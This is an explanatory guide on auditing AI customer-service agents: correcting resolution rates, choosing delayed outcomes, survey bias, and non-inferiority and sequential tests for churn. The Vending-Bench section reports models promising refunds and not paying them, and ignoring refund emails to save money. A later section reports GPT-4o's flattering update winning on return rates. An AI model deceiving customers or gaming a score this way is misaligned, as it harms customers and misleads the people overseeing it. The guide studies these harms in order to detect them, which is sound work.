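Suppose a company's software records 700 of 1,000 conversations as resolved. The company links its chat, email and phone records and finds that 140 of those 700 customers came back about the same problem within seven days. A follow-up survey suggests that another 105 never came back but had given up. The number of problems solved is then

700 − 140 − 105 = 455

and the resolution rate is 45.5%, not 70%. Counting only the returns would have given 56%. At $0.99 for each recorded resolution, the company pays $693, or $1.52 for each problem that the agent solved, if all 140 customers returned through a new chat or another channel.

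The lower rate shows that the 70% needs correcting before anyone uses it as evidence of good service. The agent didn't necessarily cause these failures, because some problems have no quick solution, and repeat contact was common on Taobao even though human workers handled most of the chats.

The gap may be much smaller at some companies. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked other Intercom users how often customers came back on another channel after Fin had marked a chat as resolved. Nobody who replied had measured the rate. One user, at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month, had done a few audits and typically found only a handful of resolutions where the customer was still struggling. That user mostly blamed customers for ignoring good instructions or disliking a correct answer. That may be right, but a customer who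 couldn't follow the instructions still has the problem and may leave because of it.

### When the agent takes the easy contacts

Handle time needs a different correction. Suppose human workers deal with 600 easy contacts that take 5 minutes each and 400 hard ones that take 15. Their average is

(600 × 5 + 400 × 15) ÷ 1,000 = 9 minutes

If an AI agent takes over all the easy contacts, the workers' average rises to 15 minutes, though no worker has slowed down. Their total work falls by a third, from 9,000 minutes to 6,000. A manager who looks only at the average might conclude that the workers have become careless or demoralised.

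The same shift can make a worse service look better. Suppose the workers used to resolve 90% of the easy contacts and 60% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. The agent now handles the easy contacts and resolves 80% of them. The dashboard shows 80% for the agent and 60% for the workers, but the agent resolves fewer of the easy contacts than the workers did, and the overall rate has dropped to 72%.

To correct for this, the company should compare results within each type of contact and then average them using the old mix. If the agent takes 4 minutes on easy contacts and the humans still take 15 on hard ones, the average across the old mix is 8.4 minutes, a modest improvement on 9. The Taobao results for eligible chats came from this kind of comparison.

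The company has to classify each contact as easy or hard from the customer's first message, before the outcome is known. If it labels as "easy" whatever the agent finishes, every failure counts as a hard contact and the agent never appears to fail an easy one. Escalated contacts should also stay in the agent's results. Suppose the agent fails on 100 of its 600 easy contacts and human workers then finish each in the usual 5 minutes. The human average falls from 15 minutes to 13, so the workers look faster because the agent failed.

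### When the agent inflates the measure

The errors so far have come from how people count, but an agent can also make a problem look solved when it isn't. The clearest documented examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. No real customers are involved, and the score is the money left at the end.

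Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a simulated customer that it would refund her $3.50 but did not send the money. An Andon Labs slide, which AI Engineer (2026) published from its World's Fair conference, shows the model's reasoning. The model noted that "every dollar counts", considered telling her that the refund was on its way, rejected that as dishonest, and then decided to skip the refund anyway. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2.

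A later model behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a version of the test in which models run competing businesses. Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six runs, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so stinginess wasn't necessary for success. The behaviour also varies between models from the same company. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than in earlier models and none of the deception seen in them, although Opus 4.8 also earned less.

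Andon Labs had told these models to make money, not to raise a resolution rate, and nobody was supervising them closely. The results show that a capable model may leave a promise unkept when its score depends on something else, but not how often service agents break promises to real customers.

A service metric could easily reward the same behaviour. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way will probably say thank you and leave, which Intercom would count as a confirmed resolution. A language model that checked only the conversation would probably count it as resolved too, since the text can't show whether the refund was paid. The agent may have misled the customer unintentionally, because a payment request can fail without the agent detecting the failure. In the discussion that evidueMaker began, another user suggested comparing billing records with the resolved conversations in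 which Fin was meant to act.

### Carrying out the audit

The first step is to link each customer's contacts across channels, and another user in the same discussion describes how. The company exports the resolved conversations with the customer's identity and the time of resolution, then exports contacts from email, phone and any other chat system. It puts email addresses and phone numbers into a common format and searches for further contacts by the same person within 72 hours and within seven days. The search should also include new chats on the original channel. Someone then has to read a sample of the matches, because a customer who asked about a bill on Monday may be asking about a broken router on Thursday.

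The company also checks promised actions at this stage. For refunds, cancellations and plan changes, it compares what the agent told the customer with what the billing system did. It can usually check every case automatically, which is better than sampling when broken promises are rare but costly.

Next, the company reads a random sample of the conversations that its software recorded as resolved. With 400 transcripts, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. Reviewers should sort the chats into solved, not solved and impossible to tell before seeing the vendor's verdict. The last group may be large, as it was at the food-delivery company. It helps to sample confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, since many confirmed resolutions could otherwise obscure a problem among customers who never replied.

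Transcripts don't show what happened after the customer left, so the company also has to ask customers. In the example above, 560 customers had a recorded resolution and did not return. Suppose the company calls a random 160 of them and 30 (18.75%) say that they gave up. This implies that about 105 of the 560 gave up, which gives the corrected rate of 45.5%. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 49%. The company should call after any promised date has passed, because a customer who is waiting five days for a refund doesn't yet know whether the agent solved the problem.

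Missing replies are a bigger danger than a small sample. If only 80 of the 160 answer and 15 of those had given up, the estimate is unchanged, but the corrected rate could be anywhere from 23% to 51%, depending on how many of the other 80 had given up. The company should try the same people again at other times and by other means, instead of replacing them with customers who are easier to reach. Ordinary satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues had ratings for only 17% of the chats on Taobao, although the response rate was similar with and without the agent.

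The company should run the same audit on human-handled contacts of the same types, using records from before the launch if they still exist. Suppose the recorded resolution rate was 60% for humans and 70% for the agent, an apparent gain of ten points. If the audit lowers the human rate to 50% and the agent's to 45.5%, the agent resolved a smaller share of contacts than the humans did.

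## Choosing the delayed outcomes to track

Even a corrected resolution rate covers only the first week or so after a contact. To find out whether an agent is driving customers away or leaving them worse off, a company has to choose some lagging indicators. It should start recording them before launch, so it knows how much they normally vary.

The table lists the main candidates. The times are rough because they depend mostly on how soon a customer has a chance to act. A payment dispute here means a customer asking their bank to reverse a card payment. Card networks commonly allow this for about 120 days.

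| Outcome | What it captures | When it moves | Noise | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | Customers who leave | One to twelve months, depending on contracts | Moderate | Unhappy customers stay if they are locked in |
| Downgrades | Customers who stay but buy less | One to six months | Moderate | Price rises and new plans also cause them |
| Repeat purchases | Buyers who come back | After one or two normal gaps between purchases | Moderate for buyers, high for spending | Promotions and seasons change them |
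| Complaints to the firm | Problems that people think worth reporting | Days to weeks | Moderate to high | They fall when complaining gets harder |
| Complaints to a regulator | Disputes that the firm did not settle | Months | Very high for a single firm | They rise when filing gets easier |
| Refunds and payment disputes | Money that customers reclaim | Days for refunds, up to four months for disputes | High | An agent that withholds refunds improves the refund figure |
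| Avoidance of the AI channel | Customers who no longer expect the agent to help | At the customer's next problem | High, since few customers soon have another | It is invisible if there is no other route |
| Surveyed trust | Doubts that have not yet changed behaviour | Weeks to months | Depends on the number of replies | People who reply differ from those who don't |
| The customer's own result | Whether the fault stayed fixed or the debt was cleared | Days for a fault, up to years for a debt | Varies with the task | Events outside the firm's control affect it |

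Noise depends largely on how rare the event is. A count of independent events typically varies by about its square root. The broadband company's holdout has 20,000 people, and about 300 of them leave in a normal month. Chance alone will usually move the number who leave by about 17, or 6%. If 20 people in the holdout dispute a payment, chance moves that count by four or five, or more than 20%. If two complain to the regulator, the next month's figure could easily be zero or four.

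Rare outcomes are still worth collecting because there are few enough for someone to read every case. One complaint to a regulator about a refund that never arrived may reveal a fault affecting hundreds of people who didn't complain.

### Which satisfaction scores predict retention

Churn is slow, so many companies track a survey score instead. *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention* (de Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel, 2015) tests how well such scores predict who stays. The study began with a September 2010 survey of Dutch consumers covering 93 firms in 18 industries, and a follow-up two years later asked the same people whether they were still customers. Of the 1,375 who gave usable answers, 26.9% had left.

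The researchers compared five scores built from three questions. The first question asked how satisfied the customer was, from 1 to 7. They tested the raw answer and a top-2-box score, which records only whether the customer answered 6 or 7. The second asked how likely the customer was to recommend the firm, from 0 to 10. They tested the raw answer and the grouping behind the Net Promoter Score, which many companies report. That score is the share of people answering 9 or 10 minus the share answering 6 or below. The third question asked customers who had made a request how much effort it took.

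Top-2-box satisfaction and the Net Promoter Score predicted retention best, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Each predicted better than the full scale it came from, which suggests that the difference between a delighted customer and a content one matters more than the difference between a 3 and a 4. The effort score predicted retention worst. Adding it made the model worse even among the 282 customers who had made a request, the group it was designed for. The raw answer to the recommendation question predicted best in that small group, which most resembles a service agent's customers.

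None of the scores predicted individuals well. The published correlation implies that about 82% of the customers who gave a 6 or 7 stayed for the two years, compared with 65% of everyone else. The length of the relationship correlated with retention slightly more strongly than any of the scores did. The model with top-2-box satisfaction correctly classified 65% of the customers set aside for testing, compared with 54% for a model with no survey score. Predicting that everyone would stay would have been right about 73% of the time, but would have identified none of those who left.

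The best score also varied between industries. In health insurance, energy and supermarkets, none of the five scores predicted which of a firm's customers would leave. But each industry had only 51 to 135 answers, too few to show that satisfaction is irrelevant in those three or to tell which score is best in the others.

Other research gives different rankings. Morgan and Rego's *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics* (2006) used American data from 1994 to 2000 and found that average satisfaction best predicted business performance, with top-2-box also doing well. They measured performance by the financial results of whole firms, so the two findings can both be right. A 2013 study by Van Doorn and others, which de Haan and colleagues cite, found no significant predictive power in any of the scores it tested. Zaki, Kandeil and colleagues' *The Fallacy of the Net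 Promoter Score* (2016) challenges the popular claim that one question is enough to measure loyalty. The Dutch data partly support that challenge, since most pairs of scores predicted somewhat better than a single score.

A company can reasonably choose either top-2-box satisfaction or the Net Promoter Score without worrying about which is better. However, it shouldn't use the 17-point gap between 82% and 65% to convert changes in satisfaction into changes in churn. If an agent lowers the share of highly satisfied customers by ten points, multiplying that drop by the gap gives 1.7 points of extra churn over two years, but this assumes that the Dutch customers stayed because they were satisfied. Some may have been satisfied because the product suited them and would have stayed even after a bad chat, so one correlation isn't enough evidence to forecast churn from early measures.

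### Who answers the survey

Only 17% of the Taobao chats received a rating, and the average was 3.57 out of five. If the other 83% of customers had all been furious, the true average would have been 1.4. If they had all been delighted, it would have been 4.8. Neither is likely, but the size of the error follows a simple rule:

error in the average = share who did not answer × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

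If the customers who did not respond would have given an average rating of 4.0, the error is 0.83 × (3.57 − 4.0), or about −0.36, and the true average is 3.93. Collecting ten times as many ratings at the same response rate would not change this error.

A company comparing an agent with human workers can tolerate the error if it is the same for both. The similar response rates that Wang and colleagues found are reassuring, but different kinds of customers may respond even when the rates are equal. Suppose the human workers and the agent each handle 1,000 chats and satisfy 700 customers. With the humans, 100 satisfied and 70 dissatisfied customers leave a rating. With the agent, 70 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied customers do, because satisfied customers close the window sooner and dissatisfied ones want to be heard. The response rate is 17% in both groups. If satisfied customers give a 5 and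 dissatisfied ones a 1, the humans average 3.35 and the agent 2.65, although they did equally well.

There is no sign that this happened on Taobao, but a check of all chats together could have missed it. Chats eligible for the agent were 5.8% of the total, so a five-point change in their response rate would have moved the overall rate by only 0.3 points. A company should compare response rates within the type of contact the agent handles.

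Surveys that follow the same people over time can also be skewed by who keeps replying. In the Dutch study, 15.4% of the original respondents answered the follow-up. They had been no more satisfied than those who didn't reply, but they had been more willing to recommend the firm, with a Net Promoter Score of −24 against −30. They were also older and had been customers for longer. A firm that surveys the same panel every year could therefore see its score rise because its critics stop replying.

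Churn and repeat purchases avoid survey nonresponse bias because the company's records cover every customer. The company can also use these records to check how representative its survey respondents are. If customers who never rate their chats leave at twice the rate of those who do, the ratings come from an unusually loyal group. Billing systems don't record trust, but a survey of a few hundred randomly chosen customers, with follow-up for those who don't reply, measures it better than thousands of voluntary ratings.

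### What customers say they will do

A survey can be wrong about behaviour even if everyone responds to it. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and household customers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would give a chatbot a second chance after it let them down. Gartner's analyst Eric Keller compares this to a leaky bucket, since one failure can put people off even while the chatbot improves.

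That may be right, but the 27% figure measures stated willingness. In the same survey, 49% said they would have accepted help from a company's chatbot if one had been available, while 7% had used one in their most recent contact. Keller attributes the gap to past disappointments, though some of it may exist because some of those companies had no chatbot. Whatever the cause, stated willingness was a poor guide to how many people had used a chatbot.

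Gartner (2023) found that 8% of customers used a chatbot in their latest contact, and that 25% of those would use it again. The similarity between that 25% and the newer 27% is weak evidence that nothing has changed in three years, because the older question covered everyone who had used a chatbot, whether it went well or badly, and that group was only about 40 of the survey's 497 customers.

Customers also say they would leave more often than they do. According to SalesTechStar's *New Verint Survey Reveals Rising Customer Service Expectations*, 79% of 5,000 American consumers said they would switch to a competitor after a single bad experience. Verint, which commissioned the survey, sells customer-service automation. In the Dutch study, only about 35% of the less satisfied customers had left after two years. The groups differ, and a low satisfaction score is not the same as a bad experience,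 but a deployer that used the 79% figure in its financial model would probably overestimate churn by a wide margin.

A company can observe avoidance directly by tracking whether customers whose contact with the agent failed use it again when they next need help, phone instead, or ask for a person in their first message. It can then compare them with customers whose first contact went well. Because contacts fail more often for people with harder problems, who may prefer a human anyway, the fairest comparison is between everyone offered the agent and a holdout group that wasn't.

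Repeat use is informative only where customers can choose whether to use the agent. If every contact must start with the agent, all returning customers will use it again, whether or not they trust it. Gartner (2026) advises against this requirement, arguing that customers forced through several failed AI contacts become less likely to use the tool. When customers have to use the agent, their attempts to avoid it show up in the wording of their messages. Economic Daily (经济日报)'s *AI客服成消费投诉新热点* (2026) describes a customer in Beijing, surnamed Lian, who repeatedly failed to reach a person and then looked up tricks on social media. When she told the chatbot that she would complain to the regulator, she reached a person in five seconds. A rising share of first messages that try to get past the agent in this way would be an early warning of lost trust.

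Some customers avoid the company altogether. Gartner found that people were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot for their latest service problem. The company sees only a drop in contacts, which looks like success. A broadband firm can check for this by dividing contacts by known faults. If its network records 1,000 dropped connections a week both before and after the AI agent's launch, but the number of customers who report one falls from 200 to 120, the other 80 have found help elsewhere or given up.

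### What China's complaint figures can show

Regulators' complaint statistics are among the few delayed outcomes that outsiders can see. The China Consumers Association publishes national figures twice a year, and in August it reported on the first half of 2026. Jiang and Yang (姜 and 杨, 2026) write in *上半年涉及AI客服的投诉有所增多*, a report for Workers' Daily, that the association's main finding on AI was an increase in complaints involving it. People complained that companies refused to honour promises, that it was difficult to reach a human and that answers were inaccurate.

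Individual cases show how the harm arises. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) describes a man surnamed Gong who paid a deposit on a used car after the seller's AI told him that the price included transfer fees. A salesperson later asked for another 1,000 yuan ($148). A resolution rate would probably have counted his chat as a success. Beijing Review's *The AI service paradox* (2026) describes a chatbot that promised a customer a coupon within 24 hours, a promise that a human worker then refused to honour. Li Ning, a management professor at Tsinghua University, calls the result "false efficiency", because the company saves money on a problem that comes back later as complaints and returned goods.

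The figures are a much weaker measure of how common the harm is. None of these reports gives the number of complaints about AI in 2026 or the year before, so the increase could be 5% or 500%. The category also combines complaints about companies' service agents with complaints about general-purpose chatbots that give bad advice on tasks such as cancelling a flight. Nobody can tell whether the risk per customer rose without knowing how many people used AI service each year, since use may have grown faster than complaints.

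Total complaints fell by 1.01%, to 985,928. This doesn't show that AI service is harmless, nor does the growth in AI complaints show that AI made service worse overall. After-sales service accounted for 26.79% of all complaints, about 264,000. Jiang and Yang's account makes clear that Economic Daily's list of AI problems describes only the complaints about AI, but the newspaper puts the list immediately after the after-sales figure, as though AI caused most of those complaints.

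Poor service can reduce complaints. Economic Daily suggests that some firms use AI to make a human so hard to reach that less determined customers give up, which improves the complaint figures. The newspaper has no data on how many firms do this. If it is right, a firm with a worse agent could record fewer complaints made to its own staff, while the complaints that reach a regulator would come from the most persistent customers.

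Complaint counts can also rise without any change in service. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre (2026) received 4,116 complaints and submissions in the first half of 2026, 50.7% more than a year earlier. It attributes the rise to greater awareness of consumer rights and easier online filing, and notes that people increasingly use AI to draft their submissions. Complaints about financial services and debt collection doubled after the centre's decisions on how lenders should assess borrowers.

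The next Chinese figures will be even harder to compare. A national standard that took effect on 1 September 2026 recommends a clear menu option for reaching a human and automatic transfer when a customer refuses AI service. If companies follow it, complaints may fall even if their AI agents don't improve. Containment would probably fall too, which in this case would be a good sign.

### When customers stay for bad reasons

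Retention records what people do and has obvious financial value, but it misses harm to customers who cannot easily leave. A contract can delay a departure, as in the earlier example of twelve-month broadband, and some unhappy customers never leave. De Haan and colleagues found that a one-point difference between a firm's average satisfaction and its competitors' mattered more for retention than a one-point difference between a customer's satisfaction and that of the firm's other customers. Their explanation is that an unhappy customer of the best firm in a bad industry has nowhere better to go.

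An agent can also raise retention by making it harder to leave. Beijing Review lists ending a shared bike ride among the basic tasks at which Chinese service chatbots often fail. A ride that a customer cannot end appears in the data as longer use, and a subscriber who gives up on cancelling counts as retained for another month. Companies should record when a customer first tried to cancel and date the cancellation from then.

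OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is a harder case, because nothing forced its users to return. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. A version called HH internally won the A/B tests because people came back more often. The team in charge of the model's tone warned that HH was too flattering, but managers approved it anyway. In its own account, OpenAI agrees that it put users' positive signals ahead of its testers' doubts, and calls this the wrong decision.

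OpenAI looked at return rates as well as momentary reactions such as a thumbs-up. Return rates are a form of retention, and they favoured the worse product. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use changes over time. A longer test might have caught the problem if people grow tired of flattery. But they might also have kept coming back, and a longer test would then have made HH look even better. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to find out which would have happened.

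The New York Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases were not confined to the April update, and they don't establish how far ChatGPT caused the crises. But they show why return rate is a poor measure of whether people are well served, since someone in distress may use the product more.

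OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches based on expert judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. A customer-service deployer has an easier task because it usually knows what the customer came for. It can check whether the router still works a month later, or whether the refund reached the bank account, instead of inferring this from customer loyalty.

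### A short set for three kinds of organisation

If a team tracks nine outcomes, one will probably look alarming by chance. It is better to choose three or four before the launch, including at least one that measures the customer's own result, and keep the others as background.

For a subscription firm, the main outcome should be churn, dated from the customer's first attempt to cancel and reported separately for customers whose contracts allow them to leave. Tracking downgrades also captures customers who are unhappy but not ready to leave. The broadband company should also track whether faults stay fixed for 30 days and whether customers who had a bad experience with the agent use it again.

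Shop customers can leave without cancelling anything, so the shop has to decide how long a customer must be absent to count as lost. Twice the usual gap between purchases is a sensible start. If regular customers buy every six weeks, the shop measures the share who buy again within twelve. Counting buyers is steadier than counting revenue, which a few large orders can distort. The shop should also track payment disputes per thousand orders and the share of promised refunds that arrived on time. Refund totals are less useful because they can fall either when products improve or when the agent rejects valid claims.

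People who depend on a public service usually can't switch to another provider, so retention is almost useless as a measure of how well it serves them. A benefits office should track whether eligible people, including those who start a claim and never finish it, receive the right payment and how long it takes. Appeals that overturn a decision are a good measure of error, but they arrive months later and miss everyone who didn't know they could appeal. The office should also phone a random sample of people who stopped making contact and ask whether they got what they needed.

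## Setting the loss worth detecting, the sample size and the decision rule

Once a company has chosen its outcomes, it has to decide how large a loss would matter. No test can rule out every loss, however small, and a company that doesn't set a threshold in advance will be tempted to pick one that suits the result. For churn, the natural starting point is how much money the company would lose.

### The break-even rise in churn

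An agent saves money on the contacts it handles and costs money when it drives a customer away. The two cancel out when

saving per contact × contacts per customer = extra share of customers who leave × margin lost per departure

Dividing both sides by the margin gives

break-even rise in churn = saving per customer ÷ margin lost per departure

Suppose the agent saves $4 per contact, customers who use support make an average of 1.5 contacts in six months, and each departure costs the company $600 in future profit. The agent then saves $6 per customer, so it breaks even if the departure rate rises by 1 percentage point ($6 ÷ $600). Among 10,000 such customers, it saves $60,000, which equals the profit lost from 100 extra departures.

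The $600 should cover all the profit the company would have earned from the customer, not only what it would have earned in these six months. The $4 should come from an audit, not the vendor's forecast. If a fifth of contacts reach a human anyway and save nothing, the saving falls to $4.80 per customer, and the break-even rise in customer losses falls to 0.8 points. Six months may also be too short, because customers who leave later cost the full $600 but don't appear in the count.

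At the break-even point, the company has driven away one customer in a hundred and gained nothing. The tolerable loss, the largest rise in churn the company decides in advance to accept, should therefore normally be lower. A limit of 0.5 percentage points would preserve at least half of the saving. The examples below use 1 point, the highest limit the saving alone could justify.

### How many customers a test needs

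Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of customers in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the churn rate on the old service, and p₂ is the rate with the agent at the smallest loss worth detecting. p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) are the variances of a yes-or-no outcome, which determine how much chance moves each group's rate. Dividing their sum by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the difference between the groups' rates due to chance.

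The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. If the agent had no effect, the measured difference would fall more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, because 80% of tests will cross that threshold when the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The loss to detect must therefore equal about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), and solving for n gives the formula. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) gives a version that works for any metric.

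Suppose 10% of customers normally leave within six months.

| Rise in churn to detect | Customers in each of two equal groups | Held out, if the holdout is 5% | Total customers, if the holdout is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,700 | 7,500 | 149,400 |
| 0.5 points | 57,800 | 29,800 | 596,200 |
| 0.25 points | 228,600 | 119,100 | 2,382,100 |

Halving the loss to be detected roughly quadruples the number of customers needed, because the formula squares the difference. To detect the same loss, a 5% holdout keeps about half as many people on the old service as an equal split, but needs about five times as many customers overall. This is because most of the random error comes from the smaller group, and adding customers to the larger one barely reduces it.

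A small holdout may therefore not be feasible. If 30% of the broadband company's 200,000 customers contact support over six months, it can study 60,000 people, far fewer than the 149,400 required for a small holdout. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point rise, it would have to hold out about 14% of those 60,000, or 8,300 people.

Waiting longer also reduces the sample size needed. In the broadband example, churn rose from 1.5% to 1.8% a month. Detecting that rise in one month's departures would take about 28,300 customers per group. If the monthly rates persisted for six months, the gap in cumulative departures would grow to about 1.7 percentage points, and the company would need only 4,900 customers per group.

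The effects may be much smaller than this. Chou, who works at Netflix, writes that the vast majority of changes to digital products affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. Replacing a human with an AI agent is probably a bigger change than adjusting film recommendations, but a company planning a test shouldn't count on any harm being large.

### Customers who never contact support

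An AI agent can hardly affect customers who never contact support, so including them makes its effect look smaller. Suppose 30% of customers contact support, and the agent raises churn among them by 1 percentage point. Churn across all customers then rises by only 0.3 points, which would take about 159,100 customers per group to detect. If the company counts only customers who contact support, it needs 14,700 per group, and it can find them among about 49,200 customers per group.

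Restricting the analysis to the users a change reaches cuts the variance of the estimated overall effect by a factor of roughly one divided by the share of users reached. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule of thumb, with about a twentyfold reduction when a change reaches 5% of users.

Dilution can also make the tolerable loss too high. The 1-point limit came from the $6 saved on each customer who uses support. If the company applies that limit to churn among all customers, it will accept a rise of up to 3.3 points among those who use support. At $600 per departure, that rise would cost about $20 per support user, more than three times the saving.

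The company has to select the affected customers the same way in both groups. It can't select only the people who completed a chat with the agent, because it can't tell who in the comparison group would have done the same. Deng and colleagues note this problem with features that users choose to adopt.

Starting from a customer's first contact with support after the launch avoids the problem, because that contact happens in both groups before the customer has experienced either service. The company should therefore assign each customer at random at that moment and count everyone it assigns, including those who hang up or demand a human at once. It should also keep counting them when they are not using support. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), a paper on testing at LinkedIn, describes the same practice of counting all of a user's activity after they enter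 the analysis, even on days when they don't encounter the change.

This design would miss any harm to customers who never make contact because they hear that support is now a chatbot. To detect that harm, the company would have to assign customers to groups before they need help, which would dilute the measured effect because some of them would never need it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

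Suppose the company puts 15,000 customers in each group. After six months, 1,500 customers on the old service have left (10.0%), compared with 1,590 with the agent (10.6%). The difference is 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.35, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.3 points. The interval includes zero, so a manager could truthfully report "no significant difference in churn", but it also includes losses above the 1-point limit. After the $6 saving, the interval runs from a gain of about $6.50 per customer to a loss of about $1.70.

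*Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that most experimentation platforms approve a change that isn't meant to move a metric if the interval for its effect on that metric contains zero. The paper points out that this rule is most lenient when there is least data. In a pilot with 200 customers per group, the interval for the change in churn would be about 12 percentage points wide. If the agent raised churn from 10% to 15%, the interval would still contain zero about two times in three, and the agent would pass.

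A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the limit, rather than the usual assumption that there is no difference, and the company has to show otherwise. Drug regulators have used such tests for decades to judge whether a new drug is acceptably close to an old one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the standard version, in which the new treatment passes if the unfavourable end of the 95% interval falls short of the limit. If the true loss is exactly at the limit, the treatment still has a 2.5% chance of passing.

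| Customers per group | Estimated rise and 95% interval, in points | Significant harm? | Loss shown to be below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0 (−5.9 to 5.9) | No | No |
| 15,000 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | No | No |
| 15,000 | 0.1 (−0.6 to 0.8) | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary test gives the same result for the top three rows, although only one of them is reassuring. In the bottom row, the agent does real harm but stays within the limit. FDA's guidance includes a similar case, in which a drug meets the non-inferiority standard but is measurably worse than its comparator. The agent in the bottom row would still earn the company about $3 per customer, so the company should decide before it sees the data whether it would keep an agent that makes money but loses customers.

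MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, applied this method to a delayed harm. The AI helped radiologists read scans and cut their reading workload by 44%. The risk was that they would miss tumours that were then found before the next screening, which are called interval cancers. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the trial used a non-inferiority design for this outcome, and the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. The reduction wasn't statistically significant, but a non-inferiority trial doesn't need to prove an improvement.

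A non-significant result can still be good evidence of safety, as an earlier MASAI analysis shows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 1.2 times as many cancers as those without it (interval 1.0 to 1.5). The improvement narrowly missed significance, but the lower end of the interval was about 1.0, so a meaningful fall in detection was unlikely.

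The sample size for a non-inferiority test depends on the distance between the limit and the true effect. If the agent has no effect on churn, the company needs about 14,100 customers per group for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 1 point. If the agent raises churn by 0.5 points, the distance halves and the company needs 57,800 per group. With 15,000 per group, that agent would pass only about 30% of the time, even though it is within the limit. Alcain and colleagues say that companies often abandon non-inferiority tests because of sample sizes like these and go back to checking whether the interval contains zero.

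EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European drug regulator, calls it bad practice to raise the limit until a feasible test can meet it. If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, the researchers should say so. EMA also rejects using assumed advantages elsewhere to justify a wider limit. Because a break-even calculation weighs the saving against churn, this is another reason to measure the saving first instead of assuming it.

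EMA also warns that sloppiness makes a harmful treatment more likely to pass a non-inferiority test, whereas in an ordinary trial it makes it harder to prove that a new treatment is better. In both cases, problems such as poor measurement or customers receiving the wrong service make the two groups look more alike. Including customers who never contact support also pulls the estimated loss towards zero, and with enough of them almost any agent will look safe.

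### Looking at the data more than once

Few managers will wait months without checking the results, but each check is another chance for random variation to produce a statistically significant difference. If the agent has no effect and the company tests at the 5% level at evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five checks and about 19% with ten. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while a method designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

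Sequential tests solve the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each check. In a group sequential test, the company fixes the number of checks in advance and divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among them. With five checks, Stuart Pocock's design requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors every time, instead of 1.96. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last check. Stopping early therefore takes much stronger evidence, while the final threshold is close to the usual 1.96.

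Other methods let the company check as often as it likes. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values for online tests that remain valid whenever the user stops the test. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes intervals with the same property that Adobe has built into its commercial testing platform. These methods have lower power at any given sample size, so a group sequential test is usually the better choice for a company with a deadline and a few planned checks.

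Ho and Thomas (2026) apply an older idea at the software company Atlassian in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*. At each check, they compare how likely the data would be under two specific hypotheses, which for churn could be no rise and a 1-point rise. With their usual settings, the test would stop and report harm once the data were 16 times as likely under a 1-point rise as under no rise, and stop and report no effect once they were 4.75 times as likely under no rise. The result of 10.0% against 10.6% is only about 2.3 times as likely under the 1-point rise, so the test would continue.

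Those settings suit a company looking for improvements, which would only miss a good idea if the test wrongly found no effect. They are too lax for judging whether an agent is harmless, because they aim for 80% power, so up to a fifth of agents that raise churn by 1 point would pass. A deployer should set that error rate much lower and accept a longer test.

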